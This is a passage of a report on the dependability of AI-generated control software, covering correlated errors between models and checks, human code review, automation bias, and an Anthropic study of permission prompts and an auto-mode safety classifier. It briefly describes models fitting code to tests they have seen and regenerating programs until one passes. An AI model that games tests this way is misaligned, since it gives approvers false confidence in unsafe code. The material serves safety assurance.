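Neither paper implies one fixed limit for all software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and they reject the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand that other writers have often attributed to them. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than they normally run. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their figure for testing time falls from 1.1 million years for a system with ten inputs per second to 16 days for a system with one input a month. The petrol tank's trip resembles the slow system, provided earlier demands don't affect later ones.

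Cheap computing has since made long simulations practical. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the main doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the program that decides whether each result is right. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but Part 7 notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

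A company can also count evidence from before the test, such as the record of its development method. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves an 8 percent chance of failure after ten successes. A language model can build a longer record because it can write thousands of programs in the time a team needs for one. But the record helps only if the next program resembles the earlier ones, and it has to be rebuilt for each new version of the model. The records measured so far also contain many failures. In the CycleBench tests, 17 percent of programs were still wrong after the researchers had selected the best of five.

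Expert judgement is another form of prior evidence, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect safety arguments to keep needing it (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). But a small doubt about that judgement can greatly raise the estimated probability of failure. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a trip fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. In the worst case, the trip fails on every demand if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the expert's figure.

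A property that has been proved needs no test time. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where one had yet done so. Claude's proofs for open-source libraries have changed that for crashes and memory errors. Littlewood and Strigini also objected that a proof covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that objection still applies.

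Failure-free operating history counts as test time only if the new use has exactly the same mix of inputs as the old one, and if someone would have noticed every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case, in which a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. That is three times the number in the table, but the hours count only if both conditions hold. Some software, for example, has a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs turns on, and it stops doing its job in that mode. The old plants may never have produced that combination, while the new one produces it now and then. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a jammer.

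### Why a regenerated program loses its record

Test results apply only to the version of the program that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the program. After a small edit by hand, an engineer can compare the two versions and argue that the unchanged lines still behave as before. A language model asked for the same edit may rewrite the whole block, leaving few unchanged lines to support that argument. The company can repeat 25 hours of simulated demands on the new version overnight or over a weekend, but a ten-year operating record would take another ten years to rebuild.

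Regenerating a program until it passes also distorts the statistics. A trip program that fails on one demand in 500 has a 5 percent chance of surviving 1,500 demands by luck. If a model writes 20 such programs, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. An approver who receives only that program and its clean test report would wrongly have 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 500 demands. To interpret the report, the approver needs to know how many earlier versions failed and whether the model saw the tests they failed on, because a model that saw those tests may have fitted the code to them.

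### When two checks miss the same fault

Suppose a program review misses 30 percent of faults and testing misses 20 percent. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 6 percent get past both. That is correct only if a fault that escapes the review is no more likely than any other to escape the tests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the exact formula, in which ρ is the correlation between the misses:

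```
both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

If the review misses 30 percent of faults (p₁ = 0.3) and the tests miss 20 percent (p₂ = 0.2), 6 percent of faults escape both when the misses are independent. A correlation of 0.25 between the misses raises this to 10.6 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 15.2 percent. The maximum is 20 percent, when the review misses every fault that the tests miss. The review then finds no faults beyond those the tests find, although it still finds 70 percent of all faults.

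Misses can be correlated even if the people involved never speak to each other. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985, in a model of several programs written separately to the same specification. Each input has a difficulty θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs both fail on that input with probability θ². The average over all inputs is:

```
P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)
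```

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult, which makes a second failure more likely.

The same reasoning applies to checks. Suppose 20 of 100 faults are hard to find, and that within each group the review and the tests miss faults independently:

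| Faults | Missed by review | Missed by tests | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy ones | 16 (20%) | 8 (10%) | 1.6 |
| 20 hard ones | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) | 8.4 |
| All 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Ten faults escape instead of six, and most of them are hard ones. The number that both checks miss can also fall below six if the faults that are hard for one check are easy for the other. For example, a simulation can reveal the slow gripper that a reviewer overlooks, and a reviewer who asks about stuck sensors may find the misplaced float switch lines that a simulation missed.

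### Separate programs, shared faults

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Some engineers hoped to run several versions side by side and use the majority's output, so that a fault in one version would not affect the result. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

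Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a line, several students tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Programs from different universities had failures in common, and the student with the most real-time programming experience shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson note that their result covers one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines.

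*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Combining five agents, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. More than half of the 48 never failed on the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, 115 joint failures would have been expected, but there were 429. One condition the programs had to check was whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents.

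Ron and colleagues still recommend voting. They formed every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one poor program, which accounted for more than half of the failures. The shared mistake was harder to remove. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their three programs were wrong.

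Testing is unlikely to show that two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assume independence will overestimate the pair's reliability a thousandfold.

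### One model for the code and its tests

When a company asks one model to write a program and then tests for it, the model has the program in view as it writes the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how this affects the tests, using three sets of Python programming tasks. Five language models wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers kept faulty solutions that were relatively hard to expose and had the models write tests for them. Tests written without the faulty code in view exposed 25 percent of the faults, compared with 14 percent for tests written with it in view. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

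*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models were given faulty code, 3.84 percent of the tests they wrote expected the faulty behaviour and only 2.98 percent exposed it. A test that expects the fault does more harm than a missing test, because it will fail when someone corrects the program.

A company can avoid part of the problem by having the model write the tests first, in a separate conversation, from the specification alone. But even those tests missed three-quarters of the faults that Konstantinou and colleagues had selected. A separate conversation also does not correct a misreading that the model repeats, such as its misreading of the sensor in PLCWorld.

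### Whether a different model helps

Using another company's model as the checker can miss errors that both models make, and several studies have measured how often models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent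 of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

People also fall for the same plausible wrong answers, so they too share errors more often than chance would predict. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

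A panel of models cannot reach a correct answer by voting if none of them gives it, so the share of questions on which all are wrong matters more than how often two of them agree. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. On programming tasks, graded by running the code, all the models tested failed on 7.9 percent.

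Gorbett and colleagues tested whether a checker from a different model family is better. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read 15 models' verdicts on true and false statements from the models' internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Lower correlation may not help much because the share of faults that both checkers miss also depends on how many each misses on its own. In the example of review and testing, the same drop in correlation would reduce the faults that escape both from 12.6 to 10.8 in 100. If the new checker also missed 25 percent of faults instead of 20, the gain would disappear.

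Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An engineer could ask two models whether the pump always stops when the float switch trips, and separately whether it can keep running after the switch trips. If both models say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. The method cannot detect models that are consistently wrong, as they would be if they misread the specification in the same way.

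None of these studies measured shared errors in reviews of PLC programs. Their findings support using a second model to raise objections, because a disagreement gives an engineer a specific place to look, but give much less support for counting two models' agreement as two approvals.

### Safety documents written or judged by AI

Language models also draft and review the documents that assessors rely on. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Human reviewers faced with so much text may check the presentation more than the argument.

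Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, using formal rules based on established review criteria. Most did fairly well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to act on, and the team concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Newer models may do better, but greater accuracy alone would not remove shared errors. In the leaderboard data that Kim and Garg's team examined, models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

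SafeFlow, a project of the Austrian research centre Pro2Future with Siemens and Graz University of Technology, covers more of the process. *SafeFlow*, by Jelidi, Kajmakovic and colleagues, describes an assistant that draws on safety standards, product documents and a project's configuration. Its outputs include hazard analyses, safety functions, tests and safety documentation. The assistant answered 70 percent of an official functional safety exam correctly, enough to pass, and its test code for PLC programs was 93 percent correct. The project's poster doesn't include the number of tests behind the 93 percent figure or how the team judged them.

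An exam score of 70 percent also means nearly a third of the answers were wrong, and an error in a hazard analysis can spread to everything based on it. Suppose such an assistant chooses the petrol tank's faulty trip level of 900, for a sensor that reports a percentage. It writes the figure into the safety requirements, the trip program uses it, and the test sets the simulated reading to 901 and confirms that the pump stops. The safety document correctly states that the program meets its requirement and passed its test. Automation bias may lead a reviewer to accept the figure too, since all four documents use the same one. A reviewer would catch the mistake by checking the figure against the sensor's data sheet rather than against the other documents.

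## What a human reviewer finds in generated code

An engineer reviewing generated code has to notice problems that no tool has flagged, including omissions. This is difficult even for a competent engineer with plenty of time and only one program to read. For example, a reviewer will compare a trip level with the sensor's data sheet only if it occurs to them that the level might be wrong.

### A missing interlock

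Suppose the waterworks pumps water from an underground reservoir up to its tank. An engineer asks a language model for a program that opens the outlet valve and then runs the transfer pump when an operator presses Start. It should stop when the operator presses Stop or the motor overloads. The model returns this:

```
(* Stop and overload take priority over Start *)
IF StopButton OR MotorOverload THEN
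    TransferOn := FALSE;
ELSIF StartButton THEN
    TransferOn := TRUE;
END_IF;

(* Open the outlet valve, then start the pump *)
OpenValve := TransferOn;
PumpRun := TransferOn AND ValveIsOpen;
```

The program compiles, its comments are accurate, and it does everything in the request. It also keeps the pump running when the reservoir is empty, which can destroy a pump that relies on water to cool its seals. The program lacks an interlock, a condition that blocks an action while it would be dangerous or damaging. The reservoir has a low-level switch, so the correction is short:

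```
PumpRun := TransferOn AND ValveIsOpen AND NOT ReservoirLow;
```

To find the omission, the reviewer has to work out what the program is for, preferably before reading it. From a drawing of the reservoir, pump, valve and tank, an engineer can list everything that should stop the pump and then look for each item in the code. A reviewer who starts with the code can easily check only the lines that are there, which are all correct. The plant's signal list may also help, because it includes an input, `ReservoirLow`, that the program never reads. A tool could flag the unused input too, but not if the installers never connected the switch to the PLC.

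The reviewer also has to follow the signals from one cycle to the next. In the cycle when the operator presses Start, `TransferOn` and `OpenValve` become true, but the pump stays off because the valve needs several seconds to open. Hundreds of cycles later, the valve's limit switch indicates that the valve is open, and the pump starts.

A reviewer who traces the corrected program in the same way finds a new problem. When the reservoir runs low, the pump stops but `TransferOn` stays true, so the pump restarts by itself as soon as a little water flows in. If the level hovers around the switch, the pump may start and stop repeatedly until the motor overheats. Moving `ReservoirLow` to the first condition, next to `MotorOverload`, would cancel the request, and an operator would have to press Start again. Whether that is better depends on whether anyone is on site at night.

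Then there are the faults and interruptions that the request did not mention:

| Situation | What the program does | What the reviewer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The valve jams shut | Keeps the pump off | Whether another program raises an alarm |
| The limit switch sticks at "open" | Starts the pump against a closed valve | How long the pump can tolerate this |
| The wire to the Stop button breaks | May ignore the button | Whether a broken wire gives the same signal as a pressed button |
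| The PLC restarts during a transfer | Stops the pump or starts it again | Whether the controller keeps the value of `TransferOn` through a restart |

The answers are in the wiring diagram, the pump manual, the controller's settings and the operators' memories, so a reviewer who has only the source file cannot complete the table.

### How many faults careful readers find

Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of small programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other, that programmers wrote and reviewed themselves in a training course. Those who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code, and faster reading reduced that share. They reviewed their code before compiling it, so some of these defects were slips that a compiler would have caught.

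In 2006 SmartBear, which sells review software, published a study of about 2,500 code reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. When reviewers read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87 percent of cases. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and people may read quickly because the code is simple, so the figure is weak evidence that reading faster makes reviewers miss more defects. Still, the two studies together suggest that a careful review of a 600-line program takes about three hours and leaves many faults.

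A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) gave a race condition as an example of what a quick review misses. "In three minutes, you're never going to find that," the developer said. A race condition is a fault that appears only when two events happen in a particular order. In control software, one could occur when a valve reports "closed" in the same cycle that the pump receives its start command.

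The most useful recent figure comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), in which the median review done without AI found 50 percent of the issues planted in the code. The researchers wrote or adapted 12 Java and Python programs, between 75 and 528 lines long, and put 48 issues into them. They avoided obvious faults, such as those that crash the program. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, carried out 72 reviews, some of them with AI.

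Much of that half would not affect how a pump runs. Only 22 percent of the planted issues in the Java programs and 36 percent in the Python programs were functional faults, such as wrong logic. The rest concerned documentation, structure and other qualities that affect how easy code is to maintain. Years of programming experience made no significant difference to a developer's chance of finding an issue. However, all but one of the participants were working developers, so the result does not mean that a beginner would do as well.

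### Automation bias

In the inspection studies, people read code without an automated assessment of it. Reviewers of generated code usually have one, such as passed tests, a clean compilation or the model's own summary. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a reviewer overlooks a missing interlock because every check passed. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation from the machine, for example by accepting a "fix" that removes a necessary condition.

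Skitka measured both in a 1990s experiment, reported in *Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft by using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

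Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six.

The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced events about 81 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Warning reviewers that language models make mistakes may therefore do little to change how they review. Because the aid was right most of the time, it raised the students' overall score from about 84 correct responses to 89. Removing automated checks from code review would likewise do more harm than good, but reviewers are most likely to miss the faults that remain after the checks.

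Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on this bias and found it in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that people check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. An engineer with one program and enough time has fewer distractions than Skitka's students, who were busy with the joystick throughout. The bias may therefore be weaker in a single careful review than in the cockpit experiments, but maintaining attention over a long series of approvals is a separate problem.

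#### Whether accountability helps

A signature makes someone accountable, and some evidence suggests that accountability leads people to check more. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than other students.

The results for professionals are less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios with similar failures, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Mosier's research to support its proposal for testing whether people understand AI-written work. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the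 link between feeling accountable and checking does not show that the feeling made them careful. A company cannot count on a signature line to make an engineer feel accountable if they don't already.

### What reviewers do when they know AI is involved

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to test whether reviewers skim or distrust code when told that a model wrote it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. A comment and coloured highlighting attributed some sections to CodeForgeAI, an AI tool that did not exist. People had written all the code before October 2021. Each section was labelled for some participants and not for others, so a difference in behaviour had to come from the label.

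Participants looked longer at a section when it had the label, by up to 60 percent for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations, which Khojah and colleagues used to measure thoroughness, did not change. Twenty of the 32 said they had judged both kinds of code by the same criteria. The others had applied different ones, for example by paying more attention to whether the logic was correct.

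The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. Even a participant who used the full ten minutes on a 77-line file read at about 460 lines an hour, more than twice the rate that Kemerer and Paulk found effective.

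The label included the prompt, which fourteen participants used either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. One prompt was for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin, but the description inside the function referred to Fahrenheit, so a reviewer could find the mismatch by comparing the two. The same comparison would not reveal the missing interlock in the pump program, because the prompt also omits the reservoir level.

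Another study cited by Khojah and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. That is sensible if someone else wrote the tests, but tests written by the same model may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

Trials at Meta also suggest that reviewers check AI-generated code before approving it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that writes a patch in response to a reviewer's comment. When the reviewer's screen displayed the patches, reviews took longer, and engineers reported feeling obliged to check each patch before accepting the change. Meta then collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen but kept them visible to the programmer who had submitted the code, and the extra time disappeared. The trials measured review time rather than faults, but they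 show that a small change to the screen can affect whether a second person reads the AI's code.

#### Unstated requirements

The closest parallel to the missing interlock comes from web programming. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI coding tool on tasks that needed security features the instructions did not mention. Two participants found such a problem. One saw at once that the generated code took the user's identity from the submitted data rather than from the secure login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI about further security concerns and learned of a type of attack they had not considered.

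The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had security holes. Fourteen sessions are too few for a reliable percentage, and the participants were writing programs, not performing a formal review. But the two successes suggest that a control engineer could make a habit of looking for a particular protection the code should have and of asking an open question about what is missing.

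#### An AI review as a starting point

Tufano and colleagues also tested whether an AI review helps a human reviewer. Some reviews began with comments from GPT-4, and others with a list of all the planted issues, which the researchers had compiled but presented as the work of an AI.

| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | All issues reported (average) | Different lines with comments |
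|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete list of planted issues | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

GPT-4's comments covered an average of 42 percent of the planted issues before the developers began. The developers added very little and finished with the same share as those who had no help. They kept 89 percent of GPT-4's comments and mostly stayed on the lines it had pointed to. Developers working without AI looked in different places from one another, so their comments covered more of the code. The additional issues found in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. GPT-4 missed some serious issues, including a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base 8.

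The AI reviews didn't save time either, even when they were complete, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own.

Language models have improved greatly as reviewers since then. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (November 2026) reported a test with 65 planted defects in scientific code. Automated checks and an AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, together stopped 64 of them. The AI reviewer rejected 46 and named the planted defect in 44 of those rejections. It also rejected more of the 69 defect-free changes than any other model in the comparison, although most of its objections pointed to real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

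The defects differ from those in the 2024 experiment, so the two detection rates are not directly comparable. Still, a good AI reviewer may now find many of the faults that half of a group of experienced developers would miss. This makes the AI reviewer more useful, but also gives the human reviewer more reason not to look for faults beyond those it found.

### What the engineer knows that the program doesn't show

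The case for a human reviewer rests increasingly on faults that cannot be detected from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions with one planted bug each. Some bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, while others were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. One function used `AND` where it needed `OR`, so it scheduled aircraft maintenance only when a plane had reached both its limit of flying hours and its limit of flights, when either should have been enough.

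For bugs of the second kind, the detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on how much of the convention a reader could infer from the code. A flat-rate tax calculation was relatively easy to question because the arithmetic looked too simple. The maintenance rule looks just as reasonable with `AND` as with `OR`. A cause-and-effect rule for a petrol tank can have the same fault, and a reviewer who does not know which combination of signals is dangerous cannot detect it by reading the program.

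The experiment used only a handful of functions and no human reviewers. It shows where an AI reviewer needs more information, but an engineer would find these faults only if they knew the convention and thought of it during the review. A company could also write the convention into the specification so that automated checks could apply it every time.

There is more direct evidence that experts find faults in the material that automated checks rely on. The PLC engineers who audited the Agents4PLC benchmark found defects in more than a third of its tasks. An engineer could also have spotted the misread gripper sensor in PLCWorld by comparing the generated properties with the task description.

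In both examples, it helps to compare the specification with something outside it, such as the original request or the equipment, and the same is true for the reservoir pump. An engineer who has replaced the seals of a pump that ran dry will probably look for `ReservoirLow` first. Someone from another department may read Structured Text just as well but have no reason to look for it. A review therefore benefits from a person who knows the plant, even if an AI model is better at finding errors in the code as written.

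### Whether engineers keep the skill to review

Engineers learn much of this by writing programs, making mistakes and finding out why the equipment behaved unexpectedly. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes supervision harder because people lose the skills they no longer use. Language models could have the same effect on code reviewers. The best evidence so far concerns how people learn.

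In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. The developers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference could have been due to chance.

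The gap was largest for questions on debugging, where a person has to find and explain an error in code, and smallest for questions on what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result. Their explanation is that both groups read code during the tasks, but those without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. A reviewer may therefore be able to explain every line of the pump program correctly and still not notice how it can fail.

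The way the developers used the assistant made a large difference:

| Use of the AI assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
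| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who scored well may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The four developers who made the most checks with the AI's help scored lowest, having learned the least about what they were checking. Their result is still a warning for companies that want junior engineers to review code by asking another model whether it is correct.

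The experiment lasted about an hour and measured how well people learned something new, not whether an engineer with 20 years of experience forgets how to review code. In a control department, the risk is likely to appear later, when people who learned to program with AI replace those who learned without it.

Some engineers already report less practice at reviewing code. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers rated reviewing other developers' code lower when working with AI than without it. The paper attributes this to greater trust in AI-generated code than in code from people, and suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant. Self-reports of how people work can be wrong, as the eye-tracking study showed. If these are accurate, engineers are reading less code while reading it is becoming their main contribution.

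### From general software to control engineering

Neither Tufano's nor Khojah's team had control engineers review PLC programs, and Skitka's participants did not review programs at all. The automation bias finding should carry over to PLC review better than some of the others, because it came from a task that involved watching gauges and responding to alarms, which is closer to control room work than to office work, and it does not depend on a programming language. The limit on reading speed probably applies in some form too, although 200 lines of Python and 200 lines of Structured Text do not take equal effort to read, and ladder logic has no lines of text to count.

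The 50 percent detection rate is harder to apply to control software. Control engineers may do better on safety programs, which consist largely of short combinations of library blocks and may come with a cause-and-effect matrix to check against. They may do worse on ordinary control programs with many timers and retained values, where a fault depends on what happened several cycles earlier. Tufano and colleagues also had the developers in the 2024 experiment review programs that required no special knowledge, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, whereas much of a reviewer's job on code for a pump or a gas valve is to provide that knowledge.

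Few controlled studies measure what human reviewers find in AI-generated code, even in general software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review AI-written changes, but its data cover only what reviewers say they do, so it called for experiments on automation bias, fatigue and skill.

*Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* compared 21 ways of wording prompts to generate PLC code on 25 industrial use cases, with programs for Siemens and Beckhoff controllers. The study first assessed the programs with a text-similarity score and a language model, and human experts then reviewed whatever was critical to safety. Structured prompts more than doubled the score for safety compliance and nearly halved the effort of manual correction.

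These results describe the quality of the code and the work of correcting it, not the share of dangerous faults that the experts caught. To measure that share, researchers would have to plant known faults in PLC programs, including missing interlocks, and count how many the engineers found. The study also left real-time behaviour, communication delays and recovery from physical faults to later tests on hardware. The stuck limit switch and the broken wire in the pump example are physical faults, so a good score for the program's text would not show what happens when either occurs.

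## How approval becomes a formality as code volume grows

Even a careful engineer with plenty of time to review one program misses many of its faults. Approval becomes even less reliable when more programs are waiting. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, roughly the limit for a careful inspection, and can concentrate for four hours a day. If AI agents produce 20,000 lines a day, the reviewer can read 800 of them, or 4 percent.

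### More code than the reviewers can read

The company then has four options, which it can combine:

| Option | In this example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | 25 engineers read for four hours a day | Salaries, and the time to find 25 people who know the plant |
| Slow the generation | The agents write 800 lines a day | 96 percent of the output |
| Read selectively | One engineer reads the 800 lines that seem most dangerous | Any faults in the other 19,200 lines |
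| Sign unread | One engineer approves everything in four hours, at 5,000 lines an hour | The approval adds nothing to the automated checks |

The first three options need a decision from someone who controls the budget or the schedule. If nobody makes that decision, the reviewer still has to clear the day's work and signs the code without reading it.

Selective reading depends on knowing where to look. A reviewer who picks 4 percent of the lines at random and finds half of the faults in them has a 2 percent chance of finding any given fault. Reading every line that sets a pump output would work much better and would expose the misplaced float switch lines in the tank program. The reviewer could still miss an interlock that nobody wrote, because there is no line to select.

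Delays begin before the work exceeds the reviewer's capacity. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a day on average. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average change spends 1/(10 − *a*) days waiting and under review, where *a* is the number of changes arriving per day. With eight arrivals a day, that is half a day. If a coding tool raises output by a fifth, to 9.6 changes a day, the average rises to two and a half days. A modest gain in programming speed can therefore make the reviewer look like the cause of the delay and create pressure to approve faster.

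Few waterworks need 20,000 new lines a day, but a firm that builds control systems for many plants could reach that volume with tools that generate a whole project in minutes. The amount of code to review can also grow without any new functions. If an engineer asks for a three-line correction and the model rewrites a 600-line block, the reviewer must read for three hours instead of a few minutes. Installing new code only during scheduled plant outages limits how often it goes into operation, but concentrates approvals in the days before each outage.

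### Fifty approvals in a row

The most direct measurement of repeated approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

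Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who saw it after 50 or more earlier requests. Some of that decline may be a selection effect, since testers who click quickly see more requests in a session.

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 percent. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, which would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent. Testers were also less likely to refuse the commands the classifier missed than dangerous commands in general, so testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

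The study is limited evidence about engineers. Anthropic published it to justify making auto mode the default in its product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. They also judged single commands, which takes seconds, while an engineer approving a pump program may have an afternoon to review it and will be there when the pump starts. The 13.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many faults a control engineer would catch. The decline over a session is more relevant, because any job can involve a series of routine approvals.

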